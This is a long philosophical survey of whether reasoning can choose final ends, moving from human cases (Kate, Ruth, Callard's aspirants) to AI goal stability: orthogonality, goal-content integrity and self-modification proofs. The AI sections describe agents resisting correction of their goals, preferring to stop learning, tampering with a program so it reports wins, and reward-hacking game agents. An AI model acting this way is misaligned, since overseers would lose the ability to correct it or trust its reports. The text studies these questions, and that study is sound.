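Sparks and Wright have a case that tests the third claim. Sherlock is an addict who knows that the drug is ruining his life and judges that he should stop. He takes it anyway, though no overwhelming craving forces him to. We can suppose that his judgment is true and that he reached it by careful thought. A defender of the third claim could say that Sherlock doesn't really believe he should stop, but that seems unlikely if he has just poured half his supply down the sink. It is more plausible that a person will be moved by such a judgment insofar as he is rational, and that Sherlock is not being rational at this moment. But we can't predict from this weaker claim whether he will act on his judgment.

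## Can a person have reasons to take up an end they do not yet have?

Sherlock already half wants to give up the drug, but a person may not care at all about something worth caring about. Suppose Ruth's brother Tom, the accountant, has never liked classical music and is wondering whether to take an evening class in it. He may want to relax, or to have something to talk about with a woman at work. Then the music is only a means, and he would drop it if something else worked as well. Or he may say that he is going because great music is worth loving for itself. But he doesn't love it yet, so it is hard to see how its value could move him. Reasons that come from his present ends seem to give him only a new means, and he doesn't yet have the reasons that would come from the new end.

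### Wanting something to live for

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, a revision of a 1994 article, argues that someone can choose an end as a means and still go on to pursue it for its own sake. His example is Kate, who as a teenager had no idea what to do with her life but badly wanted to settle on a career. She chose surgery because it looked like the career she wanted, which is ordinary instrumental reasoning. Once she had chosen it, she no longer had the end of settling on a career, because she had achieved it. Her end was now surgery, and she gradually came to care about it for its own sake.

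Schmidtz calls Kate's teenage end of finding a career "maieutic", after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieved it by coming to have other ends. Once she has found a career, she stops looking for one, but her reasons for operating are as good as ever. If she had instead become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would have had no reason to carry on once she stopped caring about prestige.

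Schmidtz argues that people can choose a thing for one reason and pursue it for another. He considers the objection that the two reasons must be the same an implausible claim about human psychology. Becoming devoted to writing may have helped him get a university job, and he may have known that it would, but it hardly follows that he will lose the desire to write when he retires.

A more serious objection is that Kate's wish for a career was one instance of a general wish to find something to live for. She never fully satisfies the general wish, so perhaps she still pursues everything as a means to satisfying it. Schmidtz replies with the example of her marriage. If Kate's husband were only a means of having someone to live for, then after his death in a car accident she would look for a replacement, as she would if her kettle broke. She can't, because she had come to live for him in particular.

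Schmidtz thinks that even the end a person starts with can acquire a justification. People begin with an instinct to survive, but it weakens if they find nothing to survive for. That gives them a reason to look for something, and once they have found it, staying alive is a means to it. He compares the original desire to a launching pad, which a rocket needs and then leaves behind. Every end the person then has is backed by some rationale, so Simon's regress no longer has to stop at an end that is simply given.

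But a circle of this kind can support a bad set of ends as well as a good one. Schmidtz suggests comparing ends by how much they would give a person to live for, which depends on whether the work feels important, suits her talents and is hard enough. Kate loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it can't give her the sense of competence that surgery does. A chess grandmaster may be perfectly satisfied and still have chosen badly, if chess has withered his capacity to care about anything else. The feuding man does well by most of these standards, since the feud is difficult, he is good at it and his cousins depend on him. Schmidtz therefore aims to show only that final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se".

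In that sense Kate does choose her end by reasoning, though she starts from a wish she already had, and it takes years of habit to turn the choice into devotion. Hume could accept all of this. Schmidtz also thinks this account answers Aristotle's sentence better than an appeal to constitutive means does. Someone working out what to live for is deliberating about ends, whereas someone choosing a tie to go with a suit isn't deliberating about whether to wear the suit.

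### Not knowing what it will be like

Kate had to estimate how much surgery would give her to live for. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that for some choices nobody can make a reasonable estimate. She borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and learned every scientific fact about colour. When she walks out and sees something red, she learns what red looks like, which she could not have learned in any other way.

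Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative. It is also personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be you, perhaps by replacing your deepest preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative, while having a child is both for most people.

Ruth had her son at twenty-two. Suppose she decided to have him in the way most people recommend, by imagining what motherhood would be like for her and comparing it with life without a child. Paul's argument is then:

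1. To choose rationally on this basis, Ruth needed at least a rough value for what each life would be like.
2. She could not know what having her own child would be like until she had one.
3. So she could not give that outcome even a rough value.
4. So her choice was not rational on this basis, and neither would the opposite choice have been.

The unknown in an expected utility calculation is usually the probabilities, but here it is the utility. The standard rules for choosing without known probabilities don't help, because they still require some knowledge of the utilities. A cautious diner may order steak instead of unfamiliar seafood to rule out the worst dinner on the menu, but he has to know roughly how bad a bad seafood dinner is. Paul accepts that Ruth might have guessed right, but denies that a lucky guess would have made the choice rational.

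The third step looks doubtful. Ruth has never had a kidney stone and doesn't know what it is like, but she can reasonably put a very low value on having one because of what other people tell her. Paul would reply that Ruth needed to know how intense the joy or misery would be for her, and parents' reports on this differ. Ruth could still make an estimate from those reports, though it would be a poor one. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, also concludes that cases like Paul's raise no difficulty for standard approaches to rational choice.

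The change in Ruth's preferences is harder to deal with. At twenty-one she may have cared most about travelling, and at twenty-three she would not have given up her son to travel. Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) thought that judging such a choice by either set of preferences would arbitrarily favour the younger or the older Ruth. Paul later suggested that a person might choose rationally if she wanted to acquire new preferences, whatever they turned out to be. If Ruth wanted this, she could rationally have a child, but reason would not have chosen caring for a child as her new end. Agnes Callard points out that the same wish would be an equally good reason to emigrate.

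### Learning to love music

On Callard's reading, Aristotle holds the end fixed while he deliberates, as a geometer does. But she thinks that people also work their way towards new ends, without leaping to them or calculating them from what they already value. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, calls this "aspiration" and contrasts it with "self-cultivation". Her example of self-cultivation is learning to like meat. As a vegetarian visiting relatives in Hungary, she kept refusing the food they had cooked, then decided that a good guest would eat it and enjoy it. She already valued hospitality, so she knew exactly what the change was for. Her example of aspiration is her doctorate in classics. When she began it, she could have said only that she wanted a fulfilling life. She composed Greek prose, wrote about Horace and learned Italian so that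 she could go to Rome and speak Latin there, all partly to find out what was good about doing such things.

Bill, one of her examples, takes a music appreciation class, listens to a piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect this to make him calmer at work or look sophisticated. If he says he is doing it for the intrinsic value of music, the words sound hollow, because he doesn't yet appreciate that value.

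*Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* (Katsafanas 2019) describes a comparison Callard makes in her book between two students in such a class. One wants a good grade and would be happy to get it without hearing anything in the music. The other also wants the grade, and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony, but she would refuse any shortcut that didn't help her appreciate music. Callard says the second student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she can't yet fully grasp. Part of the reason appeals to her now, such as the grade or the chocolate, and part belongs to the music lover she is trying to become. Tom could have a reason of this kind. He would not see the full value of music on the first evening, but he might see enough to know that he was missing something.

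In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) concludes that such reasons are not internal in Bernard Williams's sense, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has. A follower of Williams can say that the student must already have some faint liking or curiosity, and that sound deliberation from there leads to the class. Callard replies that this doesn't give the student a firm enough starting point. At the Hungarian dinner, Callard could judge by her aim of hospitality whether she had succeeded. The student can't judge her success by her faint liking, because if she found after a month that she enjoyed the loud parts, she would suspect that there was more to hear.

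Katsafanas doubts that any of this requires a new type of reason. He once detested running but wanted to enjoy it. He kept going because he liked being outdoors with a clear head, and he eventually came to love the running itself. He argues that he had ordinary reasons at every stage, and that their balance changed as running got easier and he noticed new things in it, such as the pleasure of mastering his fatigue. The music student can also say something about her goal, at least that people she respects hear something in symphonies and she wants to know what it is. Most of us act on goals we understand no better. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review, objects that Callard's aspirants have no desire for their pursuits, only an intellectual respect.

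Katsafanas may be right that ordinary reasons are enough. Callard's observation would still hold, because a person can sensibly distrust her present taste and correct it by a standard she only partly understands. She usually has to get that standard from teachers and people she admires. A boy in the feuding family also has uncles he admires, and he may feel that the feud has something noble in it that he is too young to see. He can work at seeing it as patiently as Bill works at Brahms. Callard says in her essay that she assumes the changes she discusses are for the better, so the boy can't use her account to tell whether he is learning something or being ruined.

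Callard also disagrees with Paul about parenthood. As Thomason explains in *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, prospective parents spend time with other people's children to see what being a parent would be like, and they decide to go ahead partway through a longer change. Paul would say that this time teaches them how to look after a child but very little about having their own.

On Callard's account, reason guides a person towards the new end for months or years without choosing it at any one moment. Tom may start to like a slow movement because somebody has pointed out that its tune is the opening theme played backwards, and it would be hard to say how much of his liking came from listening and how much from thinking. This counts against the sceptic's view that reason only gets Tom to sit and listen, and that listening alone makes him like the music.

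### Choosing when nothing settles the matter

Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, describes a pupil who, unlike Tom, thought he had neither a teacher nor a rough idea of where he was going. The Germans had killed the young man's brother in 1940, his father had gone over to the collaborators, and his mother lived only for him. He could stay with her or leave to join the Free French. Sartre thought that no principle could decide it. "Love your neighbour", for example, could refer to his mother or to his fellow soldiers. His feelings couldn't decide it either, because he couldn't be sure he loved his mother enough to stay until he had stayed. Even when he picked an adviser, he would already know roughly what advice he would get. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose, which meant inventing an answer. On this view, reason can at most show the young man his options before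 he chooses.

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor replied in "Responsibility for Self" (1976), where the term "strong evaluation" first appears, according to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*. To evaluate strongly is to judge some desires worthier than others, and not just stronger or more convenient to satisfy. Taylor argues that the young man is in agony because his mother and his country both have claims on him that he didn't invent. If choosing created such claims, he could end the agony by declaring one of them void, or give himself a terrible dilemma about whether to buy an ice cream. And if he set every claim aside before choosing, he would have no way to see one course as better than the other. He would just be going one way, as someone might turn left out of a station, without choosing between values.

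Sartre's defenders can say instead that the young man invents only the order of the two claims, which is much easier to believe. Taylor would still give reason a larger role. The young man can try to put into words what he only half understands, such as whether he wants to fight out of loyalty to his brother or out of shame about his father. Some descriptions will be truer than others, and finding a truer one may change what he wants. But he may describe everything accurately and find that both claims still hold.

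Chang distinguishes choices that change a person through some later event, as having a child does in Paul's argument, from choices that change a person in the act of choosing. Suppose Ruth has thought as hard as she can about medicine and research, and neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year for research should decide the matter, but it doesn't. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal.

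Ruth could toss a coin, or drift into whichever job came up first. Chang thinks she could also commit herself to medicine by putting her will behind it, and that doing so can create a reason she did not have before. The needs of future patients would then count for her in a way that the equally real needs of people helped by research would not. Marriage works similarly, since a husband has reasons to care about his wife's plans that he doesn't have to care about those of an equally admirable stranger. For Chang, a commitment can create such reasons only when a person's existing reasons leave the matter open. Ruth's existing reasons permit either end, so she can gain more reason to pursue one by committing herself to it. The boy could not make the feud worth joining in this way if there were already decisive reasons against it.

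Raz would deny the last step, since he thinks that merely adopting a goal gives nobody a reason. Another worry is that if Ruth created the reason by willing it, she could cancel it the same way on the morning of her first anatomy exam. After ten years she could not drop medicine so easily, because she would have patients who relied on her and skills she had spent those years learning. But those are ordinary reasons, and Schmidtz's Kate has them too. On the first evening Ruth has only her commitment, and Chang has to explain how that differs from simply picking medicine and hoping it turns out well.

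## Would a highly intelligent machine have reason to change its goal?

People such as Tom and Ruth take up new ends over the years, and reasoning at least helps them do it. Many researchers who worry about advanced AI expect a highly intelligent machine to be less flexible. They say it might understand that people found its goal pointless or harmful and still pursue it with ever greater skill.

### Any goal at any level of intelligence

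The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this view its usual form, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He claims that on a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, more or less every point represents a possible agent. A machine far more intelligent than any human could therefore have as its only final goal counting grains of sand, or making as many paperclips as possible.

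The phrase "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple machine might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He relies heavily on this restriction. He takes no stand on whether Parfit was right to call the man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays irrational, because he needs only the claim that such a man could plan brilliantly. He likewise argues that even if there are moral facts that would move anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to understand them fully.

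Bostrom therefore doesn't need Hume's claim that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, though he thinks it would help his argument. A machine might believe it ought to stop making paperclips, and even have some desire to stop, but have a stronger standing desire to continue.

None of this shows that a machine would keep the goal it started with. A machine could begin at any point on the graph and later move to another. Bostrom needs a second argument to explain why it would keep its original goal.

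### Judging a new goal by the old one

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The basic AI drives* (2008), argues that almost all advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagines a machine that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. It would then work against everything it had cared about, so while it still loves books, it has a reason to guard against the change. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity" and argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later.

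Suppose a machine wants only paperclips and has one year left to run. It could change its goal to restoring marshland. It would still make a few paperclips to use in that work.

| | Keep the paperclip goal | Switch to marshland |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Hectares of marsh restored | 0 | 300 |

The machine has to decide before it has switched, so it counts paperclips, and switching would cost it 980,000 of them. Once it had switched, it would count hectares and approve of what it had done. But that future approval makes no paperclips, so it has no weight in the decision. The general argument is:

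1. The machine chooses whatever it expects to score highest by its present utility function, *U*.
2. If it keeps *U*, it will go on choosing what scores highest by *U*.
3. If it switches to another function, *V*, it will choose what scores highest by *V*, and this will usually score lower by *U*.
4. So switching usually scores lower by *U*, and the machine will usually refuse to switch.

This applies only to final goals. The machine would drop the goal of buying steel wire as soon as it found a cheaper material.

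Omohundro and Bostrom both describe exceptions, in which a machine might have reason to change its goal. A machine short of memory might delete a part of its utility function that it never expected to use. It might acquire a desire for revenge and let its rivals see it, to deter them from attacking. It might come to value keeping promises for its own sake, because trading partners who could check this might offer it better deals. It might also have had a goal about its own goals from the start, such as becoming compassionate. In all these cases, the machine changes its goal because the change serves the goal it already has, not because it discovers that the old goal wasn't worth having.

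Bostrom admits that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift. For example, someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake. He suggests that this person may already want to become someone who cares about another person for their own sake. On that account, such a parent resembles Schmidtz's Kate, who chose surgery because she wanted something to live for.

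### Which machines would rewrite their goals?

Omohundro's argument assumes that the machine foresees how it would behave after the change and judges this behaviour by its present goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out mathematically what happens when either assumption fails. With each action in their model, the agent does something in the world and also selects the utility function it will have at the next step.

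Their example is a chess program that finds a bug. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can reset its utility function so that every situation scores 1, the maximum. To see how different agents would respond, suppose ten games remain, a win scores 1 and a loss 0, and the program expects to win eight games if it keeps its goal. If it resets the goal, it will no longer care how it plays and will lose all ten.

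| Agent | How it expects to play after a reset | Function it uses to score later games | Value of keeping the goal | Value of resetting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Makes no difference | The one it will have then | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | As well as it does now | Its present one | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Carelessly | Its present one | 8 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal so that losing earns the maximum score. The ignorant agent is indifferent between keeping its goal and changing it, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal.

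Everitt and colleagues prove this last result for realistic agents in general. If such an agent starts out acting as well as possible by its original utility function, whatever it turns itself into will go on doing so. It may rewrite its code to run faster, for example, but it won't make changes that are harmful by that function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent of this kind would not modify itself, but the proof assumed that the agent makes a change only when it brings a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues do without this assumption, so their proof also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

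The theorem also assumes that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and knows what each change would do. The agent's utility function scores only what happens in the world, not what happens to its own goals. What it observes next depends on its outward actions, not on changes inside it. These last two conditions exclude several of Bostrom's exceptions, so the theorem and the exceptions are consistent. His trading partners respond to the machine's goals, and his machine that wants to become compassionate has a goal about its own goals.

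Everitt and colleagues define realistic agents as ones that choose by their original function, so they call it "nearly tautological" that these agents do well by that function. They also have reservations about such agents. If the designers got the function wrong, a realistic agent would resist correction. If the designers meant the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent would prefer to stop learning. It might also keep its goal but tamper with the chessboard program so that it reported wins.

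The hedonistic agent gives up chess, but not because it has found something more worthwhile to do. None of the three agents evaluates whether winning at chess is worthwhile.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that a really intelligent machine would ask. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine an argument that uses Bostrom's thesis to show that AI might wipe out humanity:

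1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises but think "intelligence" means something different in each. People who defend the first premise have in mind general intelligence, the kind human beings have, only more of it. In his 2014 book, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and one of the things human beings do is think about which goals to have. The second premise is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. This is true even if instrumental intelligence is part of general intelligence, because the second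 premise is then true only of that part.

Müller and Cannon then try using a single meaning throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they see no reason to believe the second. A person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up, so a machine that surpasses people at almost everything should be able to do the same. They list four ways to deny that it would:

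1. Intelligent agents are unable to reflect on their goals.
2. They are able to, but would not do so.
3. They would reflect on their goals, but never revise them.
4. They would revise their goals, but still not act on them.

In their view, all four conflict with the fact that human beings sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be dangerous. Programs already play Go better than any human being, but they threaten nobody because they consider only the board. A dangerous program would have to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think this broadly couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to assume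 that the machine could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. This example supports their argument less than they suppose, because the general never asks whether the war is worth winning. She drops a subgoal to serve a larger goal, which is what Bostrom expects a clever machine to do.

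Müller and Cannon consider two ways of repairing the argument. Its defenders could say that no goal is better than any other, so a machine could not discover a better one by reflecting. But they would then have to defend this relativism, and would find it hard to explain why human extinction would be bad. Alternatively, they could say that the machine would see what is right and not care. Müller and Cannon think this is possible, but that it would need a good deal of argument. They don't conclude that AI is safe, since a machine with great instrumental skill could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

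### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He goes through the four denials and relies on only one.

He rejects the first, because a superintelligence can by definition do whatever human beings can do, including reflect on its goals. He also rejects the fourth, because he defines a machine's "goal" as whatever it acts towards, so a machine that had really revised its goal would act on the new one. On the second, he thinks a superintelligence would probably reflect on its final goal sometimes, since human beings do so more than other animals. How often it would do so is an open question and may depend on how people design it.

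He defends the third denial, with some exceptions. Suppose something prompts the paperclip machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To answer, it needs a criterion for comparing goals. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its criterion is still how many paperclips each goal would lead to. By that criterion, the better goal is nearly always the one it already has.

Häggström answers the charge of arbitrariness along the same lines. He grants that a superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing everyone would be bad. But intelligence also involves rejecting falsehoods, so a cleverer agent is less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it is false that killing everyone would be bad, as long as the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "reduces happiness", the machine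 will agree that killing everyone would be bad but go ahead anyway, because its goal is to win at Go, not to increase happiness.

He suggests that human flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion about what we want. The closest human comparison he can find for the machine's steadfastness is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. Ruth was certainly confused about what she wanted, but it would be odd to call Tom's new love of music a symptom of confusion.

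Häggström's main exception is a threat. A more powerful machine, which wants to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip machine and reads its goal in its source code. It orders the captive to adopt ecosystem preservation as its own goal. If the captive refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the captive obeys, the captor will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The captive could make only a million paperclips by itself. Even if it gave the promise just one chance in a billion of being sincere, obeying would be worth 100 million paperclips on average. So it gives up its goal, and it does so for the sake of paperclips. (Häggström notes that a newer and disputed account of rational choice, functional decision theory, might tell it to refuse, because agents that never give in to blackmail are less likely to face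 it.)

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its real goal must always have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier".

Häggström later admits that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that a superintelligence could have a stable goal of that narrow kind. The assumption would be false if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn and would then have to act on. He calls the claim that such truths exist the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it, but concedes that if it is true, most of his reasoning fails and the paperclip machine would probably give up its goal.

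Even then, humans might not be safe. If it were objectively true that only pleasure matters, a machine that acted on this truth might replace us with something that produced more pleasure from the same amount of matter.

### Understanding morality and caring about it

Bostrom claimed that intelligence is independent of final goals. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) argues that his critics often attack a different claim, that intelligence is independent of skill at moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still care only about paperclips. It would be able to reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it.

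Dung also doubts that internalism, the view that whoever sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, would protect anyone. He reads it as a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about behaviour. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics may argue expertly about right and wrong and be completely unmoved by it. They deny only that such a professor is making genuine moral judgments. They could say the same about a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips.

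In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the share who hold both is probably lower.

*The domain of orthogonality*, a forum post, argues against Bostrom that if moral truths motivate whoever knows them, they would rule out a large part of his graph. Bostrom and Dung can both answer that they would rule out only agents that fully grasp those truths. But then a machine could surpass us in virtually every domain and still fail to grasp something that ordinary decent people grasp. Müller and Cannon can fairly ask whether such a machine would be superintelligent in the sense that the first premise requires.

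Human beings pose a problem for Dung, because they revise their final goals. He suggests that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This isn't convincing, since people go on hunger strike, and on this account Ruth's wish to look after the sick would not be a final end.

His better suggestion is that a machine's goals may come from its training in a way that has little to do with its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, programmers write a rule that rewards some results, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. They can do this with almost any rule. In some video games, systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as the programmers intended. But a system that can only play a video game can't consider whether circling is worthwhile. Dung himself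 leaves open whether a machine trained under just any reward rule could acquire all the abilities a superintelligence needs.

The moral philosopher Peter Railton (2020) suggests in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that there may be a "root connection" between learning about the world and learning to respond to what matters ethically. If so, nobody could remove a machine's ethical sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence.

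Infants have to predict the people around them, so they learn to represent what others want and believe, including when this differs from their own wants and beliefs. By the age of three or four, children question an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair. Railton cites research that finds psychopaths, despite their popular reputation for cool rationality, poor at controlling impulses and at foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. He also thinks intelligence at its best is cooperative. Self-driving cars that share their data will learn to drive safely faster than cars that each keep it for their own advantage. A selfish schemer couldn't build a community of people who share what they know, although he could exploit one that already exists.

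This evidence comes almost entirely from one social species whose young depend on adults for years. Predicting what people want is also different from giving it any weight, since a good con artist predicts what victims want without giving it weight. Railton's machines would need to do more than predict, because he wants them to give "intrinsic weight" to other people's goals. As Dung points out, Railton never claims that a superintelligence must be moral. His suggestion is compatible with Bostrom's thesis but, if correct, would make the paperclip machine much less likely.

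### Must the present goal be the judge?

Müller, Cannon and Häggström disagree about whether a machine whose goal is to make paperclips must judge other possible goals by how many paperclips they would produce. They disagree partly because "utility function" can refer either to a description of everything an agent prefers or to a formula that programmers have stored in a machine.

If a machine's utility function is only a description of its behaviour, the claim that it will preserve its goal is true but not very informative. Everitt and colleagues point out that any behaviour is optimal under some utility function, namely one that assigns the highest value to that behaviour. So if the paperclip machine thought about marshes for a week and then gave up paperclips, we could still find a function it had been maximising all along. Häggström answers Lindenfors in this way. But to know which function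 describes the machine, we would first have to know how it would respond to reasons for changing its goal, which is what we wanted to find out.

If the utility function is a stored formula, the argument makes a prediction that can fail. The three chess agents start with the same function but treat the bug differently, because the function that scores chess games doesn't determine how an agent evaluates a change of function. The designers or the training have to determine that separately, and they might produce another kind of agent that evaluates a change by considering what harm its present goal does.

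Häggström can say that avoiding harm was then part of this agent's real goal. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it allows a machine's real goal to be as vague as "do whatever is most worth doing". Such a machine would have to work out what that involved, much as Wiggins's deliberator works out what a good life involves. It could give up paperclips for marshes without changing its final goal, and accepting this would concede most of what critics such as Müller and Cannon argue.

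Häggström's point about criteria has the same limit as Simon's regress, since an agent can assess a goal by a standard other than that goal. A machine that wants only paperclips has no other standard, but one with several final goals could judge one of them by the others, as Ruth judged her idea of excellent research by her concern for patients. Bostrom allows that people whose goals conflict may want to change some of them. Häggström is therefore right about the paperclip machine he describes, but he assumes that paperclips are its only standard. Whether advanced machines will be like that depends on how people build them.

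### How likely such a machine is

Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible. He says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, would be easy in practice. He makes a separate claim, with little support, that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis modestly, as the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Such a goal could still be very likely, just as most newly qualified doctors care about their patients although nothing guarantees that they will.

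Recent critics have argued mainly that the paperclip scenario is unlikely. Heylighen calls it "highly unrealistic" because he thinks that intelligence and values develop together. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to the assumption that a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of morality or of human instructions. It cites work by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini on the moral understanding of language models, which makes the models much less prone to exploit badly worded goals. Dung's distinction between understanding and caring applies only partly here, because a model that declines to exploit a badly worded goal has behaved well, not just shown that it understands. The same work accepts that a system's goals may generalise in unintended ways in new situations.

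Häggström replies that a risk is a probability, so uncertainty about the Tall Order can lower the risk without removing it. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if machines keep the goals they start with. Suppose she also thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that any sufficiently intelligent machine would reason its way to harmless goals. Her estimate is then 0.7 × 10, or 7 per cent. To ignore the danger on these grounds, she would have to be almost certain that reflection would make machines harmless. But the 10 per cent figure depends on how often training produces harmful goals, which she can't work out from the orthogonality thesis.

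Following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, Häggström also describes a possibility between Bostrom's thesis and the Tall Order. If Bostrom is right, a machine whose goal changes could end up with almost any goal, and if the Tall Order is true, it always ends up with the same one. In the intermediate case, it could end up with one of several goals, depending on the goal it started with. Designers could not then give a machine whatever lasting goal they liked, but they could try to give it a starting goal from which it would reason its way to a good one.

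## What happens in artificial systems that can revise goals or reason about their values?

Researchers have been designing programs that change their own goals since at least the 1980s. More recently, they have also tested language models' stated preferences and how well the models keep to an assigned goal. A program's goal can change because the program has judged the goal by some standard or has had to describe the same goal in new terms. It can also change because training or the wording of a prompt has altered the program's behaviour, without any judgment about the goal.

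### An agent that may change any of its attitudes

*Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (Doyle, 1988) describes an agent that at each moment consists of a set of beliefs, desires and intentions. Some of these are comparative, such as a preference for sun over rain. Each step of reasoning replaces the current set with another, and the agent may drop desires as well as beliefs. Doyle notes that this is unconventional, because philosophers and economists usually treat preferences as fixed or slow to change. The agent can reason without a fixed goal, unlike most problem-solving programs, which search for a route to a goal they are given.

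The agent treats a change of mind as an action and chooses the change with the highest expected utility. In one of Doyle's examples, someone wants a quiet life but sees how much this interferes with everything else they want. They can go on frustrating one desire or another, or give up the desire for quiet and satisfy the rest. Here the person evaluates one end by their other ends, which Bernard Williams would also have allowed.

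Doyle also describes two ways for an agent to choose when several new states of mind may fit the change it intends. In "predicted" conservatism, the agent ranks the states by its present preferences. In "ratified" conservatism, it accepts a state only if that state ranks at least as high as all the others by the preferences the agent would have in it.

Suppose the agent has to give up either quiet or company, and currently prefers quiet. Under the predicted standard, it should choose quiet. Under the ratified standard, it may choose either, because it would be equally pleased with the result whether it became a lover of company or a lover of quiet. The ratified standard would also allow the paperclip machine to change its goal to marshland, since it would approve of the change afterwards. Häggström's argument that the machine would keep its goal depends on the predicted standard.

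Doyle's agent can revise these standards too, because it can have and change preferences about its preferences. But each revision still relies on preferences that the agent has in some state, so Doyle does not escape Simon's regress. Doyle also notes that an agent's preferences may be too incomplete to make any action the rational one. The agent may then have to adopt temporary preferences in order to act.

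This framework is mathematical, and Doyle says the AI systems of his day rarely had such a clear structure. He shows how a program could represent the evaluation of an end, but building a program that evaluates ends well is much harder.

### Noticing a surprise and forming a new goal

Programs that use goal-driven autonomy do change their goals while running. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, explains the method and describes work on using it to control unmanned underwater vehicles, which may be out of contact with their operators for weeks. Suppose an operator tells one of these vehicles to map a stretch of sea bed. It makes a plan, predicts what it should observe after each action, and then goes through four steps:

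1. It notices a surprise. It expected to move 200 metres and has moved five.
2. It looks for an explanation, and concludes that it is caught in a fishing net.
3. It forms a new goal, which is to get free.
4. It chooses among its goals, putting escape first and leaving the mapping for later.

*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* introduced ARTUE, an early program that works out what goals to pursue when something unexpected happens. The method is useful because designers cannot foresee every situation. If they could list the right goal for each one, Aha says, the program would only have to look it up.

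The third and fourth steps still need a standard for choosing the new goal. In the basic method, the designers supply it. Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha explain in *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy* that these programs need a great deal of knowledge about their surroundings, including what counts as a discrepancy and how to resolve it. Their program, LGDA, learns this knowledge. Aha also describes a program that uses reinforcement learning to learn which goals to give the units in a strategy game. Such a program can improve its rule for choosing goals, but it needs some measure of success to learn from, and it does not evaluate whether that measure is good.

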